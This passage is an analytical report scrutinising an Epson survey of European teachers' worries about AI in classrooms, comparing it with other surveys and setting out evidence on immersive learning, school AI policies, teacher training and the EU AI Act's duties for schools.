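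Epson also deserves some credit for naming the polling firm, admitting that the results were unweighted and giving the size of each group. It also published findings that do little for its sales. In *Powrót do podstaw*, only 25% of teachers said that traditional materials help limit students' constant access to AI, which weakens the case for printers as an answer to chatbots. Only 14% said that students enjoy using such materials. 78% agreed that AI has an important role in education if schools use it carefully, which doesn't suggest an attempt to frighten people.

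Epson also seems to have asked one question twice. In September 2025, 58% of teachers said that using AI to complete schoolwork harms learning, and in summer 2026, 68% did. With random samples of these sizes, chance would explain a difference of up to about 3.5 points. The 2026 survey left out the Netherlands and Portugal, which were in the 2025 one, but that probably doesn't explain the whole rise. If each country supplied an eighth of the 2025 sample and 68% of teachers in the other six already agreed, only 28% of Dutch and Portuguese teachers could have agreed. That is hard to believe, especially as 69% of Dutch teachers agreed with a similar complaint about AI and learning.

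The change may therefore reflect a real rise in concern. It may also be partly due to the season, differences between the panels, or the exclusion in 2026 of teachers responsible for IT, who might be keener on AI. Epson publicised 58% as "more than half" a year earlier, so it does not need a figure as high as 80% to run a campaign.

Epson's commercial motive is a reason to ask for the questionnaire and to be more sceptical of results that bear directly on what the company sells, though it doesn't make the finding false. The recommendation that follows the 80% figure in the release is much more closely tied to Epson's products than the figure itself.

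### From worry about AI to projectors

After the survey results, Epson argues that human skills such as critical thinking, creativity and leadership will matter more in a future dominated by AI. It says these skills can be developed through immersive learning, in which it includes virtual reality, augmented reality and projectors. Virtual reality (VR) usually means a headset that replaces the wearer's view with a computer-generated scene. Augmented reality (AR) adds digital objects to a view of the real world, often through a phone or tablet.

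None of the nine published figures supports any step of this argument. A teacher can worry about the pace of AI without being interested in projectors.

The claim about human skills is the most plausible step in the argument. Epson attributes it to academics and cites a University of East London article about preparing graduates for future jobs. Many teachers share this view. In the research that Education Business covered, 64% across Europe named critical thinking as the most important skill for a job market dominated by AI. Their forecast may be wrong, since teachers have no special knowledge of future job markets, but schools have good reasons to teach critical thinking anyway. The forecast is also not evidence that schools should choose projectors over class debates.

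To back its claim that immersive learning builds these skills, Epson cites an article in the American magazine EdTech on the "four C's", usually critical thinking, communication, collaboration and creativity. The link in Marteklas's article dates the EdTech article to March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out. Sarah Henkelmann-Hillebrand, who leads on education at Epson Europe, made a stronger claim in January 2026, saying that immersive learning "is proven to help teach these uniquely human skills".

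"Proven" is too strong. Ohio State University's *Immersive Learning in Higher Education* summarises four research reviews and concludes that together they show a field still developing. The evidence is stronger that VR can help students learn a subject. Wu, Yu and Gu (2020) combined 35 studies comparing VR headsets with other teaching and found an average benefit of 0.24 standard deviations. That would move an average student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile, a modest but worthwhile gain. For AR, Garzón and Acevedo (2019) found a larger average benefit, 0.68, across 64 studies. Most research of this kind measures subject knowledge and skills, and a better biology score is not evidence of better leadership or emotional intelligence.

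Students can even learn less from a more immersive lesson, despite feeling more absorbed in it. Makransky, Terkildsen and Mayer (2019) had 52 university students use a science laboratory simulation on an ordinary screen and in a VR headset. The students felt more present in the headset version but learned less from it, and measurements of brain activity suggested that it overloaded them. This was one small study of one simulation, so it doesn't show that headsets usually harm learning.

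Teachers may find it hard to tell which has happened. *Don't forget to assess* (2021), a study based on interviews with six American high school teachers and a survey of 277 of their students, found that teachers using VR may forget to check whether students have learned anything new, or struggle to do so. Some of the teachers devised new kinds of assessment to capture the deep learning they believed they were seeing.

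Companies with a stake in the technology accept that schools need better evidence. Pearson, an education publisher, and Meta, which makes VR headsets, plan to develop a framework for judging immersive content, so that teachers can see more clearly "what works and why". Pearson's Kaylee Seely said teachers want to be sure that the experiences they bring into class are based on learning science and match their curriculum.

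The step from immersive learning to projectors has the weakest support. Epson's source is EdTech's *Modern Projectors Offer Immersive Learning Opportunities Across Campus* (2025), an interview in which Ramzi Shakra, a senior product manager at Epson America, recommends projectors. The interview ends with the words "Brought to you by", which normally mark sponsored content, and Epson's blog republished it a few months later.

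Shakra describes universities projecting images onto buildings at the start of term and onto a sports hall floor before games. He says ultra-short-throw projectors, which sit close to the screen and so reduce shadows, "provide a feeling of engagement". He gives no test scores, no comparison with other equipment and no example from a school.

Whether a projector is immersive depends on how a school uses it. *Learning Across Realities* (2021), an overview of VR and AR in education, describes the ideal technology for creating a sense of presence as one that surrounds the senses, minimises distractions and tracks the body's movements. A room with moving images on every wall has some of those qualities, but a single projector showing slides at the front of the class has almost none, and many schools already own one. Findings from headset studies therefore can't simply be applied to projectors,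 although Misco rightly points out that projection lets a whole class see the same thing and costs less than headsets.

Few teachers have much experience of immersive learning. Education Business reports that 77% said they saw regular use of the technologies in their school "not often or never", and 55% wanted their school to introduce them or use them more. Misco described the 77% as teachers who "have not yet experienced immersive learning in their schools", which ignores those who had seen it occasionally. A head teacher who wants to know whether it would work could borrow the equipment for a term, teach the same unit with it in one class and without it in another, and give both classes the same test.

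## What other surveys of teachers and students found

Teachers were not asked about Epson's headline claim in any other survey found so far, so there is no direct check on the 80% figure. But several organisations have recently asked teachers whether they feel overwhelmed by AI, whether it harms students and whether they use it themselves. The best evidence comes from Germany, one of the six countries in Epson's survey.

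The *Deutsches Schulbarometer* (German School Barometer, 2026), which the Robert Bosch Stiftung commissions regularly, has the strongest design of these surveys. The polling firm forsa picked teachers at random, each with the same chance of selection, and weighted the answers by type of school, age, sex and federal state. The main drawback here is that the fieldwork ended in early December 2025, seven months before Epson's began.

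Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, has more recent data. Its research arm interviewed 501 secondary teachers by telephone in late May and June 2026. In August, Bitkom's president, Wintergerst (2026), presented the questions and results in *Wie stehen Lehrkräfte zur Digitalisierung der Schulen?*, alongside a press release, Bitkom's *Schule und KI* (2026). Two October releases, Bitkom's *Lehrkräfte geben sich gute Noten* (2026) and *7 Prozent der Lehrkräfte haben schon ungeprüft Noten durch KI vergeben* (2026), probably draw on the same interviews. Like Epson, Bitkom has something to gain, and it used the August results to call for an AI budget of €15 per student per year.

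The Bavarian grammar-school teachers' association, the bpv, surveyed about 3,300 teachers, and bildungsklick published the results in *Bayern* in September 2026. Pearson, which sells digital learning materials, covered the UK in *Teacher confidence in AI grows, but call for more training* (2026). The Ipsos poll of American teachers offers a contrast from outside Europe.

In the table, the German questions appear in translation, and those without quotation marks are paraphrases.

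| Sponsor or source | Sample | Date | Method | Question or claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epson, six European countries | 1,227 teachers, perhaps plus trainees | July–August 2026 | Online panel, unweighted | Worry that AI "is entering the classroom faster than schools can manage" | 80% |
| Robert Bosch Stiftung, Germany | 1,547 teachers and heads | November–December 2025 | Random sample, online, weighted | "What are currently the greatest challenges for you in your work as a teacher?" (open answer) | 5% named AI |
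| Wintergerst for Bitkom, Germany | 501 secondary teachers | May–June 2026 | Telephone, weighted | "Do you see AI more as an opportunity or a risk for students' education?" | 66% opportunity, 29% risk |
| Bitkom, Germany | Probably the same 501 | Published 12 October 2026 | Probably the same | Fear being unable to keep up with technological progress | Almost a third |
| Bitkom, Germany | Probably the same 501 | Published 27 October 2026 | Probably the same | Feel overwhelmed by AI | Half |
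| Bitkom, Germany | Probably the same 501 | Published 27 October 2026 | Probably the same | Consider students' use of AI hardly controllable | 70% |
| bpv, via bildungsklick, Bavaria | About 3,300 grammar-school teachers | Published September 2026 | Association's own survey | Use AI for work | 80% |
| Pearson, UK | More than 11,000 teachers and tutors | Published June 2026 | Not stated | AI tools have had a positive impact on their school in the last two years | 29% |
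| NPR and Ipsos, US | 545 teachers | April–May 2026 | Random-sample panel, weighted | Whether AI is good or bad for school education overall | 40% negative, 49% mixed, 9% positive |

Headlines about such surveys tend to merge worry about the pace of change, belief that AI harms students, and opposition to AI in schools, though a teacher can easily hold one of these attitudes without the others.

### Worry about keeping up

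Bitkom's October results come closest to Epson's claim. All three figures are below 80%, but the share who think students' AI use can hardly be controlled is close, at 70%. The other two, on feeling overwhelmed and falling behind, are about the teachers themselves, whereas Epson's claim is about schools.

That difference seems to matter a lot. In Bitkom's results, German teachers were much more critical of schools in general than of themselves:

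- **Themselves:** 64% rated their own digital skills as good or very good, and almost a third feared falling behind.
- **Their own school:** 39% rated the staff's digital skills as poor, and 44% counted the lack of a digital strategy among the school's most urgent problems.
- **Schools in general:** 83% said German schools lag behind those in other countries on digitalisation, and 80% said politicians give schools too little support with digital education.

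Most of these questions cover digital technology as a whole, so the answers are only a rough guide to opinions on AI. Still, they suggest that much of Epson's 80% reflects a low opinion of the school system.

The British results don't follow this pattern. Only 6% of the teachers in Pearson's survey thought the education system puts enough emphasis on digital skills to prepare students adequately, and only 8% felt they were preparing their own students for a future with AI. Preparing students for that future is a demanding standard, though, and a teacher may cope well with chatbots in class without feeling able to prepare anyone for the job market of the 2030s.

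Demand for training also looks smaller in other surveys than in Epson's, where 82% wanted more training in overseeing students' use of AI and 78% wanted help with their own use. In Pearson's survey, 53% of schoolteachers thought more training on using AI would help, and in the School Barometer, 52% reported a personal need for it. According to Bitkom, only about a quarter of German teachers want to take further training on AI. Bitkom's question may have been stricter than Epson's, because the German verb it uses, *will*, can also mean intending to do something.

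When the Robert Bosch Stiftung asked teachers to name their greatest challenges in their own words, only 5% mentioned AI, compared with 46% who mentioned students' behaviour, 34% the wide differences between students and 27% their workload. The other 95% may still have been concerned about AI, because a third of respondents named just one challenge and would have left AI out if it came second. The share mentioning AI was also rising, from 1% in 2024 and 2% in 2025. Still, the result suggests that the worry Epson measured is widespread but not very intense, and both matter to an official dividing up a budget.

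Teachers also seem to be growing more confident with AI. In the School Barometer, the share who felt confident using AI tools rose from 38% to 48% in a year. In Pearson's survey, the share confident about teaching students about AI rose from 9% to 16%. Neither result shows whether teachers are learning as fast as the technology is changing. In Bitkom's more recent survey, 58% still felt unsure of themselves with AI.

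### Belief that AI harms students

Epson's 68%, the share who said that using AI to complete schoolwork has a negative effect on learning, has firmer support. The Robert Bosch Stiftung asked teachers what consequences they expected students' use of AI tools to have in eight areas, and let them choose between positive, mixed and negative:

| Area | Positive | Mixed | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual support with learning | 59% | 32% | 9% |
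| Equality of opportunity | 31% | 43% | 26% |
| Independence | 16% | 31% | 53% |
| Creativity | 13% | 32% | 55% |
| Language and writing | 12% | 31% | 57% |
| Problem solving | 8% | 29% | 62% |
| Critical thinking | 5% | 28% | 67% |
| Social and communication skills | 5% | 29% | 67% |

Teachers weren't asked whether they agreed with a statement, so a tendency to agree can't explain these answers. Those with mixed views could also easily choose a middle option. Two thirds still expected harm to critical thinking, which is better evidence of pessimism than anything in Epson's release. But many of the same teachers expected AI to help students by adapting to their individual needs, so a survey limited to that question would have produced a positive headline. All of these answers are expectations, so they don't show whether AI will have these effects.

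Fewer teachers agree when the wording is harsher. In Bitkom's survey, 42% of German teachers said that AI makes students stupid (the German word is *Verdummung*). Teachers can expect some loss of critical thinking without believing that AI makes students stupid, and some who broadly agreed may have disliked the word.

Answer options affect survey results as much as wording does. Epson's highest figure is the 88% of teachers who said students see AI as an easy way to complete tasks without critical thinking. Ipsos asked American teachers about a similar statement, that AI is "mostly just a shortcut that students use to avoid doing more work", and only 55% said it described their views extremely or very well.

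Most of that gap probably comes from how the answers were counted. Another 21% of the Americans said the statement described their views somewhat well, for a total of 76%. A further 15% said they had too little experience with AI to judge, an option Epson may not have offered, and 1% skipped the question. Among the remaining 84%, who gave an opinion, the share who agreed at least somewhat was 90% (76 out of 84). If Epson counted everyone who agreed even mildly, European and American teachers gave much the same answer.

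Overall verdicts differ more. Two thirds of German secondary teachers called AI an opportunity for education, but only 9% of American teachers thought its impact was positive. One reason is that Bitkom made teachers choose a side, whereas Ipsos offered "mix of positive and negative impact", which 49% chose. That can't explain the whole gap, because even if all of those teachers had chosen the positive side, the American total would have been 58%, still below Germany's 66%. The rest may reflect a real difference between the countries or the wording of the questions, since a teacher can see AI as an opportunity without thinking it has helped schools so far.

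British teachers are becoming more positive about AI. The share who thought AI tools had benefited their school rose from 12% in 2024 to 29% in 2026. Pearson calls this a 142% increase, which is correct but sounds more dramatic than a rise of 17 percentage points. In its release, Pearson doesn't say how many of the other 71% saw harm and how many saw no effect.

### Opposition, and worried teachers who use AI

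Few teachers appear to want AI kept out of education. In Bitkom's survey, 89% said every student should learn how to use it, and in the Ipsos poll, 78% wanted schools to teach responsible use and 14% were against it. Among German secondary teachers, 19% could not imagine using AI for school themselves. Some of them may not object to colleagues using it, so outright opposition is probably closer to one teacher in ten than one in five.

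Teachers who believe AI harms students often still want it taught. Wintergerst reports that 36% of teachers agreed both that AI makes students stupid and that every student should learn to use it. Since 42% agreed with the first statement, about 86% of those teachers also agreed with the second.

Most German teachers who expect AI to harm critical thinking also use it for work. The Robert Bosch Stiftung did not publish a breakdown of users by attitude, but its figures give a minimum. In its survey, 67% of teachers expected this harm, and only 10% had not used AI tools for work in the previous 12 months. Even if all the non-users were among the worried teachers, the remaining 57 points would be users, or about 85% of the worried group. The true minimum may differ slightly because the foundation left "don't know" answers out of its percentages.

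Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet*, a report on the Ipsos poll, describes one such teacher. Michele Naber, who teaches biology in California, uses AI to write multiple-choice questions, which cuts an hour's work to five minutes. She also has students ask ChatGPT to describe an animal and then check the answer against reliable sources. But she is frightened that people will stop questioning AI's answers.

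This is consistent, because a teacher who knows the subject can spot a bad question in a chatbot's quiz, while a student who doesn't may learn nothing from an essay the chatbot has written. German teachers who use AI use it mostly for preparation. In the School Barometer, 64% of users had it create exercises and 58% used it to plan lessons, but only 29% let students use it in class.

Head teachers can't assume that staff who use AI are enthusiastic about it or happy with how quickly it is arriving. Another German survey, described in bildungsklick's *Gefühlter Zwang zur Nutzung* ("A felt compulsion to use it"), found that nine in ten teachers use chatbots for work and that many fear professional disadvantages if they don't.

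### Why the figures for teachers' use differ

German surveys give very different figures for how many teachers use AI, with 58% in Bitkom's survey, 80% in the Bavarian one and 90% in the School Barometer. Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as use. The School Barometer included anyone who had used an AI tool for work in the previous year, even the 21% who did so less than once a month. Bitkom asked whether teachers use AI for school purposes, and someone who had tried ChatGPT only twice in recent months could reasonably say no.

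The surveys' results are much closer for regular users. In the School Barometer, 25% of teachers used AI several times a week or more, and in Bitkom's survey, 30% used it at least once a week. These figures are more useful to a head teacher who wants to know how many staff rely on AI.

AI use is higher at Bavarian grammar schools, where 80% of respondents use it. Of those, 37% use it several times a week and 15% daily, or about 42% of all respondents. The equivalent figure for grammar schools across Germany was 30% in the School Barometer. Bavaria's state-run school cloud includes AI tools, which 71% of respondents used, and this may explain part of the difference. The Bavarian survey is also about ten months newer, and teachers interested in AI may have been more likely to answer it.

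Regular use, again meaning several times a week or more, also varied by type of school in Germany, from 8% of teachers in special schools to 18% in primary schools and 34% in vocational schools. In Bitkom's survey, 76% of maths, science and technology teachers saw AI as an opportunity, compared with 63% of language teachers. An unusual mix of schools or subjects could therefore have moved Epson's results by several points.

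German figures are a poor guide to the other countries Epson surveyed. In the OECD's Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS) of 2024, about a third of teachers on average had used AI in their work, but fewer than one in five had in France. On a question similar to Epson's claims about cheating, about seven in ten teachers thought AI lets students pass off other people's work as their own. TALIS has no question on pace. In Spain, the teachers' union federation STEs-Intersindical published *La irrupción de la IA en la educación* (2026), a survey of how teachers and students use AI, which is a sensible starting point for a Spanish school.

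### Students

Epson's figures imply that between 66% and 90% of students aged 16 to 18 use AI for school every week. German reports fit that range. News4teachers' *Hausaufgaben ohne KI werden zur Ausnahme* (2026) ("Homework without AI is becoming the exception") reports that almost all students aged 16 to 19 use ChatGPT or similar tools. A year earlier, Bitkom's *Digitale Schule 2025* (2025) found that two thirds of students had used AI for school at least once.

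The same Bitkom study is a useful check on teachers' beliefs about students. In it, 23% of students admitted to having AI do their homework most of the time. Some will have kept quiet about it, but the figure is far lower than readers might assume from Epson's 88%. And 44% of students wanted AI banned for homework, so many evidently share their teachers' doubts.

Eurostat found that about four in ten people aged 16 to 24 in the EU used generative AI for formal education in 2025. This looks much lower than Epson's figure mainly because it is a share of everyone in that age group, including people who have left education. If two thirds of the group were still studying, 40% of everyone would be 60% of the students, which is close to Epson's minimum of 66%.

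Several smaller differences point the same way:

- Eurostat's data are at least half a year older than Epson's, and use has been growing quickly.
- Eurostat counted only generative AI, while Epson counted "some type of AI".
- National statistics offices draw random samples, which include young people who are rarely online. Epson's students all came from an online panel.

Eurostat's longer reference period, by contrast, raises its figure, because it counts anyone who used the tools at least once in the previous three months, including occasional users whom Epson's weekly measure leaves out. If the assumption about how many were studying is right, the share of EU students who used AI for their studies every week in 2025 was therefore somewhat below 60%.

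## Whether schools are keeping up

Epson's headline claim compares how fast AI is entering classrooms with how fast schools are learning to manage it. Teachers' opinions can't show which is faster. But researchers have counted some of what schools need to manage AI, such as written rules and trained staff, and EU law adds some duties.

Figures from England leave little doubt that AI arrived in schools fast, though they cover teachers and not students. *Artificial advantage*, a July 2025 report by the Sutton Trust, an education charity, found that 16% of teachers said they never use AI, down from 41% in April 2024. The Chartered College of Teaching reports that by autumn 2025 most teachers were using it weekly for school work. When the National Education Union (NEU) asked more than 9,000 teachers in February 2026, 76% said they used AI, up from 53% a year before, according to *AI in schools*,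 a blog post by the tutoring company Third Space Learning.

### Written rules

Eurydice, the EU's information network on education systems, produced the widest count of national rules. The European Commission's *New reports examine how AI and digital technologies are shaping education* (2026) summarises the results. Eurydice (2026) focused on lower secondary education, so its report has less information on primary schools and on the 16- to 18-year-olds in Epson's survey.

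Figures for schools' own AI rules have turned up only for Germany and Britain. Bitkom asked German teachers whether their school had clear rules. The Education Policy Institute's *How can we empower teachers to use AI without undermining their professionalism* (2026) cites a question about policies from the NEU's February survey. Hale's *New study claims just 2% of schools in England have AI strategies* (June 2026) reports on a stricter measure.

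| Measure | Where | Date | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National strategy, guidance or policy framework that addresses AI | 38 European education systems | September 2026 | Nearly two-thirds | European Commission |
| Clear school rules on AI, according to teachers | Germany | 2026 | 57% | Bitkom |
| School policy on AI for staff and students, according to teachers | Britain | February 2026 | Half | Education Policy Institute |
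| Clear school-wide staff strategy on AI | England | July 2025 | 9% of state schools, 27% of private schools | Sutton Trust |
| Formal AI strategy | England | June 2026 | 2% of schools | Hale |

The British figures don't necessarily contradict each other, because a policy is not the same as a strategy. A policy sets out what staff and students may do, while a strategy usually covers what the school wants from AI, who is in charge of it and what it will cost. A small primary school could manage well without a strategy. The 2% is also the least reliable number in the table. The original study has not been found, so it is unclear how many schools took part or what counted as formal.

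The 57% and the half are shares of teachers, some of whom may not know that their school has a policy. The true share with written rules could therefore be higher. But the teachers' answers are the better measure of whether schools are keeping up, because a policy can't guide staff who have never heard of it.

Some policies may also leave students out. Third Space Learning says that two thirds of teachers or schools (it isn't clear which) have no rules on how pupils use AI, but it gives no source for the figure. Oxford University Press' *New research shows teenagers are divided over AI use for schoolwork* (2026) offers some indirect support. Its survey of almost 4,000 people aged 13 to 18 across the UK found that teenagers were unclear about which uses were appropriate.

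Nearly two-thirds of the 38 systems, or about 25, have a national position on AI, which leaves about 13 without one. A year earlier, European Schoolnet, a network of education ministries, had asked its members a narrower question about generative AI. Its *学校教育中的人工智能* ("Artificial intelligence in school education") found that 11 of 23 systems covered generative AI in their policies and guidance. Some of the difference may be progress, but the Eurydice report could also count an old strategy that mentions AI in general but not chatbots.

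### Why national guidance doesn't produce school rules

Each of the six countries in Epson's survey has published something relevant, although ministries revise such documents often and newer editions may exist:

- In England, the Department for Education has guidance on generative AI, which leaves schools to set many of their own rules. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run separate school systems.
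- France's education ministry published a framework in June 2025. Students may use generative AI in class from about the age of 13, and using it for an assignment without permission counts as cheating.
- Germany's 16 states run their own schools. Their education ministers agreed joint recommendations in October 2024, mainly for school authorities.
- Italy's ministry issued guidelines in August 2025 for schools that introduce AI.
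- In Spain, the education ministry's technology institute published a guide in 2024, but the regions run most schools.
- Poland has a 2024 government policy on digital education, in which AI is one subject among many.

A comparison of national laws, policies and curricula by CIDREE (2025), a network of European education institutes, is a good starting point for checking a particular country.

A school may have nothing in place even in a country that has all this, because guidance of this kind is usually not binding. Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission* notes that the Commission's own guidelines on AI in teaching are not binding either. The Commission launched the new edition, which covers generative AI, on 5 March 2026, according to ETUCE's *European Commission publishes new Digital Education Guidelines* (2026).

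Schools still have to turn principles into specific rules, such as whether a 14-year-old may use a chatbot to plan an essay, which chatbot is allowed, and what happens if it writes the essay too. The head then has to make sure that staff and students know the rules. Few authorities check whether this happens. According to the Commission's summary of the Eurydice report, most education systems help schools write digital plans, but only a minority systematically include digital education in quality assurance.

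The way AI reaches schools makes the problem worse. Schools have to order projectors, which gives them time to decide how to use them, but students could start using chatbots without the school ordering anything. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *OECD Digital Education Outlook 2026* describes generative AI tools as often free to use, intuitive and "widely adopted outside institutional control". By the time a head teacher starts drafting a policy, students may have been using three or four of these tools for a year.

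One remedy is for the school or the state to provide its own tool, as Bavaria does through its school cloud. Nobody appears to have counted how many European schools have a list of approved AI tools. The Commission says only that access to advanced AI at school level is uneven. In England, the Sutton Trust found that 57% of state schools and 42% of private schools had nobody clearly responsible for monitoring the school's use of AI. A school without such a person is unlikely to keep a list of approved tools up to date.

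The Education Policy Institute concludes that teachers have adopted AI faster than many schools have been able to write suitable policies. Of the sources found, this comes closest to endorsing Epson's headline. But the institute wrote it in a summary of a meeting it held with the NEU, and the evidence it gives is the union's figure for policies, so the conclusion is not independent of the union's finding.

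### Training

In the OECD's 2024 TALIS survey, only 29.7% of EU teachers had taken part in professional development on AI for teaching and learning. Epson's figures of 82% and 78% for teachers who want more training are therefore easy to believe. But TALIS is two years older, and schools have had time to run many courses since. Epson's 82% figure is also about overseeing students' use of AI, which a course on planning lessons with a chatbot might not cover.

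Teachers who want more training may already have had some. If both surveys described the same teachers, 70.3% would be untrained. Even if all of those teachers were among the 82% who want more training, at least another 12% or so would have had some training and want more. An official who responds to the 82% figure by funding beginners' courses could disappoint that group.

In England, 83% of state school teachers used AI at least sometimes in 2025, but only 21% had received formal training in it, according to the Sutton Trust. Even if every trained teacher used AI, about three quarters of users had no formal training. In private schools, 45% of teachers were formally trained. Informal training was more common in both sectors, at 45% of state school teachers and 77% of private school teachers, and some of it may have been as useful as a course.

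The gap between teachers' use of AI and their training seems to have been smaller in 2024. Worlddidac's *OECD Digital Education Outlook 2026* reports that about 37% of teachers in TALIS used generative AI at work, only about 7 points more than the share of EU teachers with training. TALIS covers many countries outside the EU, and its definition of training is probably looser than the Sutton Trust's, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable. But use in England has since risen so quickly that training would have had to expand enormously to keep pace.

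No trial or evaluation found so far has tested whether AI training changes how teachers teach. The nearest evidence is about AI tools, not training. Worlddidac, a trade association for education suppliers, summarises a result from England in which secondary science teachers who used AI-supported tools spent 31% less time preparing lessons. It also mentions tutoring experiments in which students' pass rates rose by up to 9 percentage points when less experienced tutors had help from AI.

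Neither result shows what a course would add. A teacher may save time on a worksheet without learning how to tell whether a student understood it. The Commission's review of the research on generative AI says teachers need training and guidance, but also calls for large, representative and long-term studies in Europe.

A group of schools could test a training course at little expense by training a randomly chosen half of the volunteers this term and the rest next term, then comparing the assignments the two halves set in the meantime. This would show whether the course changed the work teachers set, which asking them whether they enjoyed it would not. If the trained teachers were no more likely to ask for drafts, explanations or work done in class, the course would need rethinking.

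### What the AI Act requires of schools

Epson's release says schools must ensure that staff have sufficient AI literacy training, which was roughly right until the summer of 2026. The EU's AI Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge to use AI systems in an informed way and to understand their opportunities and risks. Article 4 of the Act has applied since 2 February 2025 to providers, who develop AI systems, and to deployers, the people and organisations that use them in their work, which can easily include schools.

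The original text, which DATUREX reproduces, required deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff and others using AI on their behalf had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The EU then amended the article in a package of changes known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires deployers to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee any specific level for any individual.

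The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, as Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) confirms. Epson published its release just over six weeks later, but its description fits the old wording better than the new. Even the old article required only "measures", so a school could have chosen a written guide or regular meetings instead of a training course.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's account, says the Commission had proposed removing the AI literacy duty on providers and deployers and leaving the Commission and member states to encourage AI literacy. The European Parliament insisted on keeping the duty in a softer form. In the recitals, which give the reasons for the regulation, lawmakers say that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and added to the burden on smaller companies in particular. They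 still call AI literacy a strategic priority, and the Commission and member states must now help deployers with it.

If a school in Lyon buys a chatbot licence and gives accounts to its teachers and its 15-year-old students, it is using the system under its own authority. That makes it a deployer, so it must support its teachers' AI literacy. How much it should do depends on what the teachers already know, how they will use the chatbot and whom it will affect, including the students. A short course on the chatbot's errors and on student data, with an attendance record, would be a sensible start. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) says organisations should in practice document their training and awareness programmes but need not certify each person's competence.

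Article 4 applies less clearly to students with accounts. It covers staff and other people who use AI on the deployer's behalf, and a student writing her own essay is probably not acting on the school's behalf. The school would still be wise to teach her about the chatbot, but Article 4 may not require it to.

If the same student asks a free chatbot at home to write the essay, she almost certainly has no duties under the Act. The consolidated text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, exempts people who use AI in "a purely personal non-professional activity". The school has no duties for that chatbot either, unless it told her to use it, because the school isn't the one using the system. The exemption doesn't cover a teacher who plans lessons with a private account, because that work is professional, but whether the teacher or the school is the deployer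 may depend on what the school has authorised.

Most of the complaints in Epson's survey, such as students using AI to complete schoolwork, could easily be about what students do at home. A school could therefore comply fully with Article 4 and still have every problem its teachers described to Focaldata.

The AI literacy duty that Epson cites does not apply to the teachers it surveyed in Britain, one of the six countries in its sample. The Act covers deployers established or located in the EU, and those elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU. It does not cover a school in Leeds that uses a chatbot with its own students, though it might cover a British school that teaches students in Spain online.

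### High-risk uses

The Act has stricter rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Limante (2026), in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education*, a presentation by a legal officer at the Commission's AI Office, gives the four educational uses on the list. They are systems intended to:

1. decide who gets into a school or course, or assign people to one
2. evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
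3. assess what level of education someone should receive or will be able to access
4. monitor students for prohibited behaviour during tests

The wording is broad, so examples are more helpful. The ones below come from *Education and vocational training*, a European Commission guidance page on the Act.

| What the system does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Proposes grades for tests that count towards a final mark | Yes |
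| Writes reports with grades that the teacher uses in deciding final marks | Yes |
| Recommends whether a new student should join a beginner or advanced class | Yes |
| Watches students for cheating during an exam | Yes |
| Averages marks that the teacher has already given | No, because the task is narrow and procedural |
| Checks a teacher's draft exam for errors and unclear questions | No, because it improves work that a person has already done |
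| Compares homework with a database to find plagiarism | No |
| Corrects a student's pronunciation, with no effect on grades | No |

Whether an AI system is high-risk depends more on its purpose than on its technology. A chatbot that only explains fractions would not normally be high-risk, but it would be if it also graded each unit for the teacher.

Schools that use high-risk systems will have to arrange human oversight, train the staff involved and keep logs. Public bodies will also have to register their use in an EU database. Lewis Silkin points out that the training duty for these systems is more specific than the one in Article 4. A school that lets AI propose exam grades will therefore have firmer obligations than one where teachers only use it to plan lessons.

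The rules for these four uses do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities, which presumably include many systems for state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Schools have already been banned since February 2025 from using AI to infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists this among the prohibited practices.

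Regulators, with far more staff than any school, have also been struggling to keep up. Lawmakers delayed the rules by 16 months partly because the technical standards were late and national authorities had not set up their supervision in time. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard only in October 2026.

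### The Commission's plans and the unions' response

On 5 November 2026, the European Commission presented an education and skills package that mainly addresses falling achievement in basic skills but also covers AI. The Commission plans to pilot an AI Literacy Certificate from the 2027/28 school year, according to Xinhua's *EU unveils education package to tackle declining skills, teacher shortages* (2026). It will also write learning targets for AI literacy and guidance on assessing it for different age groups, according to 央广网's *欧盟推出一揽子方案应对教育挑战* (2026). In June, the Commission and the OECD had already presented a framework that describes what primary and secondary students should know about AI.

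For teachers, the package proposes an EU Teachers Agenda, with better initial training, continuing professional development and a greater say in how schools use AI. New Teacher Academies would support novice teachers and school leaders from 2027. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils sweeping reforms as student skills and teacher numbers decline* (2026) explains that the Agenda is a proposed Council recommendation, which member states have yet to adopt and which would not be binding. Digital Watch's *Council of the EU pushes for human-centred AI in education systems* reports that member states had agreed earlier in 2026 that teachers should remain central to learning as AI spreads. The plans address the right problems, but teachers who were worried in July 2026 will see little of them before autumn 2027, and British teachers may not benefit at all because the UK is outside the EU.

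The European Trade Union Committee for Education (ETUCE), which represents 4.9 million teachers and other education staff, had asked for a coherent approach while the Commission was preparing the package. At a European Parliament seminar on 18 November, its European director, Jelmer Evers, said the profession must have a central role in how schools introduce and govern AI, and called for investment in education systems and teachers (ETUCE, 2026). He also announced a handbook on AI and a database of good practice for unions and educators.

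The unions disagree with the EU most clearly over deregulation. Evers warned that it could weaken existing digital protections, and an ETUCE committee had already said that rushing through the Digital Omnibus put data protection and teachers' professional autonomy at risk. Their objection has substance, because the EU softened the duty to support staff and postponed the rules on AI grading in the same regulation, when fewer than a third of teachers had reported any training on AI. The unions also have an interest in gaining more influence for their members.

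### Which measures support the worry

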